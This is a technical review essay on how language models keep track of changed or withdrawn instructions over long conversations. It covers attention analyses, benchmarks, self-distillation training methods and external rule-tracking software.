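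A calculation based on Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, shows why the design permits both outcomes. In their simplified one-layer transformer, the chance of answering with a value equals its share of attention. If the latest value gets *w* times as much attention as each of *k* old ones, its share is

*w* / (*w* + *k*)

Suppose the latest value gets *w* times as much attention as each old value. With *w* = 20, it gets 95% of the attention when there is one old value, 50% when there are 20 and 9% when there are 200. Each old value gets little attention, but together they can get most of it. With *w* = 2,000, the latest value would still get 91% when there are 200 old ones. Attention can't remove an old entry completely, but it can make the entry's weight tiny, and training could increase *w*.

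Guo and colleagues also examined the internal states of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, when the models answered with an old value. The latest value was still present in those states, but the models had failed to select it. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states gave the latest value an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, compared with 3% to 6% with shuffled labels.

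They then shifted attention from the old values to the latest one without retraining. In five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, this corrected 90% of the old-value errors. The method isn't a general remedy, because a separate program had already identified the latest value, and a cruder version barely helped Qwen2.5-14B. But it shows that models can give the right answer with their architecture and weights unchanged.

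When models gave an old value in these tests, it was disproportionately a recent one. In one test, all seven of GPT-4o's wrong answers were one of the two most recent old values, out of 64. A general bias towards the start of the input would not produce that pattern.

Accuracy also varies widely among models with similar designs. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) asked models about one changing item at a time. Qwen2.5-7B was right 81% of the time with 64 values, while the similarly sized Mistral-7B was right 44% of the time with only 16. Storing Qwen's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 lowered its accuracy from 81% to 68% without changing its architecture.

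Stronger models have largely solved the simplest version of the problem. Guo and colleagues built 36 conversations of 384 exchanges each, in which one item had 256 old values before its current one. GPT-4o gave the current value in at most four of them, even when it could reason briefly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at greater length, were right in all 36. The dataset page for Wang and Sun's *PI-LLM Bench* lists GPT-5 among the models that consistently fail its test, but that test asks for up to 46 answers at once.

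### A few changes in an ordinary conversation

Real users rarely change a requirement hundreds of times. With three values per category, the models Chattaraj and Raj tested recalled the latest value 94% of the time.

Models have more trouble with changes that are stated less explicitly. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) reports that frontier models scored 100% on artificial histories that stated every update outright. On 78 questions about facts that had changed during more natural conversations, GPT-4.1-mini scored 82% and GPT-5.4 scored 92% when given the relevant sessions in full. GPT-5.4 fell to 77% when it had to rely on its own notes of up to 300 characters, often because the notes had lost the updated fact. Chen and colleagues found that suggestions the user rejected can also interfere, even though they were never in force.

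The strongest models still fail when each change depends on earlier ones. Guo and colleagues gave them a log of 2,048 operations, many of which moved parcels between 16 warehouse slots, and asked which parcel was now in a particular slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 and ran out of room on another nine. Both got all 40 right when given the final contents of the slots.

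That is more like keeping a running sum than ignoring an old appointment, because the answer never appears in the log. A user who repeatedly wrote "swap the keynote with whatever's at eleven" would create the same difficulty.

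## What training and external records of constraints recover

Guo and colleagues corrected most old-value errors by shifting attention inside a trained model, so those errors did not come from a fixed limit of the network. Other remedies can also provide evidence about causes. If training restores a model's accuracy on a task without changing its size or architecture, then neither was limiting its accuracy on that task.

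The inference covers only the lengths and tasks tested, and a remedy can also work by avoiding the original problem. For example, a model that learns to wait for all the details never has to abandon a wrong guess, so its success doesn't show that it has become better at abandoning guesses.

### A model that teaches itself

A model solves a task better when all the details come in one message. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) use a model's answers to such single-message tasks to train the same model on tasks whose details are split across several messages.

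The first stage teaches the model to wait for missing information, using arithmetic problems split across turns. In the early turns, the assistant says that information is missing or asks for it. Its last reply is a correct solution that the model itself wrote when given all the fragments in one list.

In the second stage, a frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher and reads the list. The student is the model from the first stage. It goes through the split conversation and writes its own replies until it has every fragment. Teacher and student then process the same final answer, written by the teacher, and at each token both assign probabilities to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student to reduce the average difference between the two sets of probabilities:

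*L* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> JS(*p*<sub>*t*</sub>, *q*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, *p*<sub>*t*</sub> and *q*<sub>*t*</sub> are the teacher's and student's probabilities at token *t*, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two match. In the snowball problem, the teacher might give "five" a probability of 90% where the student gives it 40%, because the student is still influenced by an earlier guess. Training would raise the student's probability. A small adapter stores the changes, and developers can merge it into the existing weights, so the finished model is no larger than the original.

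The table shows accuracy on 103 arithmetic problems from the test by Laban and colleagues, with ten runs of each.

| Model | List, before | Split, before | Split, after | List, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 82.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 88.0 |

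After training, the models' accuracy on split problems was 92% to 100% of their original accuracy with the list. The smallest model lost 7.6 points of its accuracy with the list in the process, while the others lost at most 4.4.

Much of the original loss came from unanswered problems and had little to do with memory. In 22.2% of its split conversations, Llama 3.1 8B still hadn't attempted an answer after receiving all the information, which counted as a failure. Training cut that share to 3.3%. If the model solved the additional problems it attempted at its usual rate, they account for about half of its 27-point gain.

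Learning to wait, the first stage, produced only part of the gain, raising Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding the second stage with ready-made early replies raised it to 60.0%, and letting the student write its own early replies raised it to 71.7%. Training a model on conversations that contain its own replies evidently helps.

Instructing models to wait worked poorly compared with training. A rule against assuming missing values lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 31.3%, though it raised Phi-4's to 67.9%. Ordinary teaching by a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B, also failed, lowering Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 39.2% to 30.7%.

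### Beyond arithmetic

Chen, Wu and Leskovec then tested the trained models on database queries and tool calls, after brief further training on 45 to 201 examples per task. Phi-4 rose from 38.5% to 82.2% on split database problems, close to its 85.0% with the list. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 42.4% to 85.0% on tool calls. These gains are measured against the untrained models, so they don't show how much came from the arithmetic training and how much from the extra examples. On tool calls, Phi-4 beat its original score with the list by more than 20 points, mainly because it had learned the required format.

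The database result is further evidence that the 42% many strong models scored on split queries in Intent-Eval isn't a fixed limit. The scoring here is more generous, but that seems unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

*Found in Conversation* gives much weaker evidence about long-running commitments. The problems had three to eight fragments, and the conversations averaged about five turns and, after training, 1,000 to 1,300 tokens. If attention to old text fades with length, conversations this short would show little of that effect. The simulated user was also cooperative. In a small check where the user gave false values and corrected them later, Llama 3.1 8B solved the problem in 139 of 200 conversations, compared with 142 with the usual user.

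*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) also reports better results on tasks split across messages, with little loss in performance when the whole task is given in one message. It uses reinforcement learning, with the model's one-message answers as a reference for the reward, so the improvement doesn't depend on one training method.

### When the user changes a requirement

Intent-OPSD, the training method that Chen and colleagues built alongside Intent-Eval, chooses the teacher's prompt based on the user's decision, because a fixed list of the user's messages works badly as a prompt when some of them no longer apply. For example, if the user suggests changing the number of bags of onions in a problem from four to two, the teacher reads the version with two bags if the user accepts the idea and the original if the user rejects it. The student always reads the whole conversation and writes the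 final answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

Across four models of 7 to 26 billion parameters and four kinds of task, average accuracy rose 10.8 points, from 40.3% to 51.1%. Training on the teacher's written answers instead gave 47.4%. Tool calls improved by 21.5 points and code by only 2.

Training raised these models' scores on ordinary split tasks from 46.1% to 59.4%, compared with 84.9% when the same tasks were given in one message. It therefore recovered about a third of the gap, far less than *Found in Conversation* did. Intent-Eval is stricter because it scores only the last reply, and Intent-OPSD has no first stage that teaches the model to wait.

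Rejected suggestions remained the hardest case, with accuracy rising from 31.5% to 38.6%, slightly less than with the simpler training. Qwen3-8B's arithmetic score fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

The effect of longer conversations depended on what the user added:

| Eight extra user messages | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions | 47.6 → 39.5 | 60.6 → 57.0 |
| Rejected suggestions | 47.6 → 26.8 | 60.6 → 35.2 |

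With neutral questions, the trained models kept 94% of their accuracy, compared with 83% without training, so training both raised the accuracy curve and flattened it. With rejected suggestions, they kept 58%, compared with 56%. Kawada's phrase about lifting the curve without flattening it fits this second result rather well, although the improvement came from training rather than a larger model.

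### Training models to follow changing rules

*StateWise* comes closest to training models to keep commitments. In its conversations, which last four to eight turns, the user adds, changes and withdraws rules about the form of the reply, with at most three in force at once. Models first learned to write out the current rules and then to answer. This taught them to record the rules without obeying them, so the study added a third stage of training, based on comparisons between pairs of the model's own replies. In most pairs, one reply followed a withdrawn rule and the other met all the current rules, and training made the second kind more likely.

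The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on 300 new conversations. A conversation succeeds only if every reply follows all current rules and no withdrawn ones.

| Version | Conversations that succeed | Current rules followed | Withdrawn rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| Trained to keep a record | 32.7% | 85.3% | 24.6% |
| With the third stage | 37.0% | 83.4% | 9.4% |
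| Original with a perfect ledger | 39.0% | 87.7% | 14.8% |

The third stage took only 59 updates, so part of the problem is easy to change. But even with a perfect ledger, more than 60% of conversations had at least one failure, so an 8-billion-parameter model evidently has trouble with these rules for reasons other than forgetting them.

The training also lowered accuracy when constraints accumulate. On Multi-IF, a three-turn test in which the user only adds requirements, the trained model scored 33.6% at the last turn, compared with 40.0% for the original. It was already 5.7 points behind at the first turn, and most of the instructions were of types it hadn't trained on, so the gap looks more like a result of narrow training than of faster forgetting. Averaging the trained and original weights restored the last-turn score to 40.7% but lost the improvement on withdrawn rules.

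### Records kept outside the model

Software can also store the rules and put them in front of the model. Zhu and Yuan tested such a method, Structured State Anchoring, on StateTrack-Bench, where each conversation has one rule. It has three parts:

1. The software places the current rule in the prompt at every turn.
2. It restates the rule as a condition that can be checked.
3. It checks each reply and allows up to two more attempts.

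On average, the first part recovered 62% of the lost compliance, the second another 14% and the third the remaining 24%. Placing the rule in the prompt increased the token count by only 13%. With all three parts, replies took 1.3 to 2.1 times as long.

Gemini 3.1 Pro improved most, from 54.0% at turn 12 to 78.4%, a gain of 24.4 points. That gain may be too high, because the 78.4% may cover all five depths instead of turn 12 alone. The main test had 25 replies per model at turn 12, so scores there should be multiples of 4%. 78.4% is not, but it is a possible score for the 125 replies across all five depths. If it does cover all depths, the gain is 16 points, from 62.4%.

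The method depends on the record being current. In a separate test, the user withdrew or changed a rule, but the record was deliberately left unchanged. Models then followed the old rule in 26 of 35 replies (74.3%), compared with one of 35 when they had only the conversation and none when the record was updated. So if the user frees Friday afternoon and the software misses the message, the assistant would probably keep refusing to schedule anything then. Even mentioning an old rule can make models more likely to follow it. When the ledger in *StateWise* listed withdrawn rules under a heading that said not to follow them, the share that models still followed rose from 13% to 38%.

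In *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate standing instructions from the rest of the conversation history. A small model classifies each user message by whether it applies to all later replies. Messages that do go into an instruction store, which the main model receives at every turn. For the other exchanges, the software measures how similar each earlier reply is to the new request. It includes the full text of close matches and a compressed version of moderate ones, and omits the rest.

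They tested Mistral 7B with rules such as starting every reply with a certain letter. The scores appear to be out of ten.

| Version | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 5.76 |
| Compressed replies, no selection or store | 7.37 |
| Selection without the instruction store | 1.95 |
| Complete system | 8.18 |

The drop from 8.18 to 1.95 is weak evidence of forgetting, because the model never receives the rule. A rule about the letter *r* has nothing in common with a request to describe a pottery kit, so the selection step leaves it out. It is fairer to compare 8.18 with the full transcript's score of 5.76. Two thirds of that improvement appeared with compressed replies alone, before the system had an instruction store. In another comparison, discarding all of the model's old replies gave 7.89 and keeping them all gave 6.63. Old replies therefore seem to account for much of the problem,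 as they did in some of the experiments that edited conversation histories. The design isn't purely external, though, because Mistral also had adapters trained on 40,000 conversations, which may explain part of the gain.

Both kinds of selection can fail. In a test, the small model found 34 of 38 standing instructions and wrongly flagged 21 other messages. The similarity measure also missed references between turns. For example, after asking for the characters and locations in a story, the user wrote "List them in the order they appear". The system left out the earlier exchange, and its answer omitted the locations. As Hong and colleagues describe it, the store never removes instructions, so the system could keep applying a rule after the user withdraws it.

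### Do long conversations need a new architecture?

Kawada calls for architectural support, which might include "hierarchical state abstractions or incremental re-verification". If this means software around the model, the anchoring results are some evidence for it. The evidence for simply listing the rules is weaker, since DRIFT-Bench's ledger helped two models and hurt two.

The evidence is mostly against needing a different kind of network for short conversations. *Found in Conversation* recovered at least three quarters of the loss with the same networks, and switching on reasoning removed self-conditioning in Qwen3's running sums. The choice between larger models and new architectures leaves out training, which has produced the largest improvements here. But these studies did not train models on puzzles that get harder at every turn, so they don't show that training would flatten DRIFT-Bench's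 curves.

*DIAL* (2026), a method for controlling how strongly a model follows an instruction, suggests that a method's design can matter as well as its training. Placing one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests kept its overall score between 1.33 and 1.49 over ten turns, while the version trained without them fell to 0.75 by the tenth. A variant called DIAL-LoRA had the same training, but when the user stated the instruction only once, it stopped following it from the second turn and ended at 0.12.

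### Dozens of turns with accumulating constraints

No training result appears to cover the most important case, in which a user adds constraints over dozens of turns and the earlier ones stay in force. Graf and colleagues built training conversations of two to eight user turns. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, uses 13,000 conversations that average 6.1 turns and 2.7 grading criteria. The 60-turn test of IntentFlow was long enough but included no standing instructions.

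Developers have started to train models to track instructions across a conversation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes exercises in which a model must keep a standing instruction, apply a conditional one only when its condition holds, combine a lasting rule with a request for one turn, and replace an old instruction. In the exercises from both Beam and *Rufus-Air*, the model practises only the last reply of a stored conversation, so it doesn't learn to continue from its own earlier replies. Training with that kind of practice added nearly 12 points for Llama 3.1 8B in *Found in Conversation*.

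The gains have not been tested beyond eight turns. SEQUOR, the 50-turn benchmark by Canaverde and colleagues, could show whether they last if it were run on one model before and after training on 50-turn conversations.
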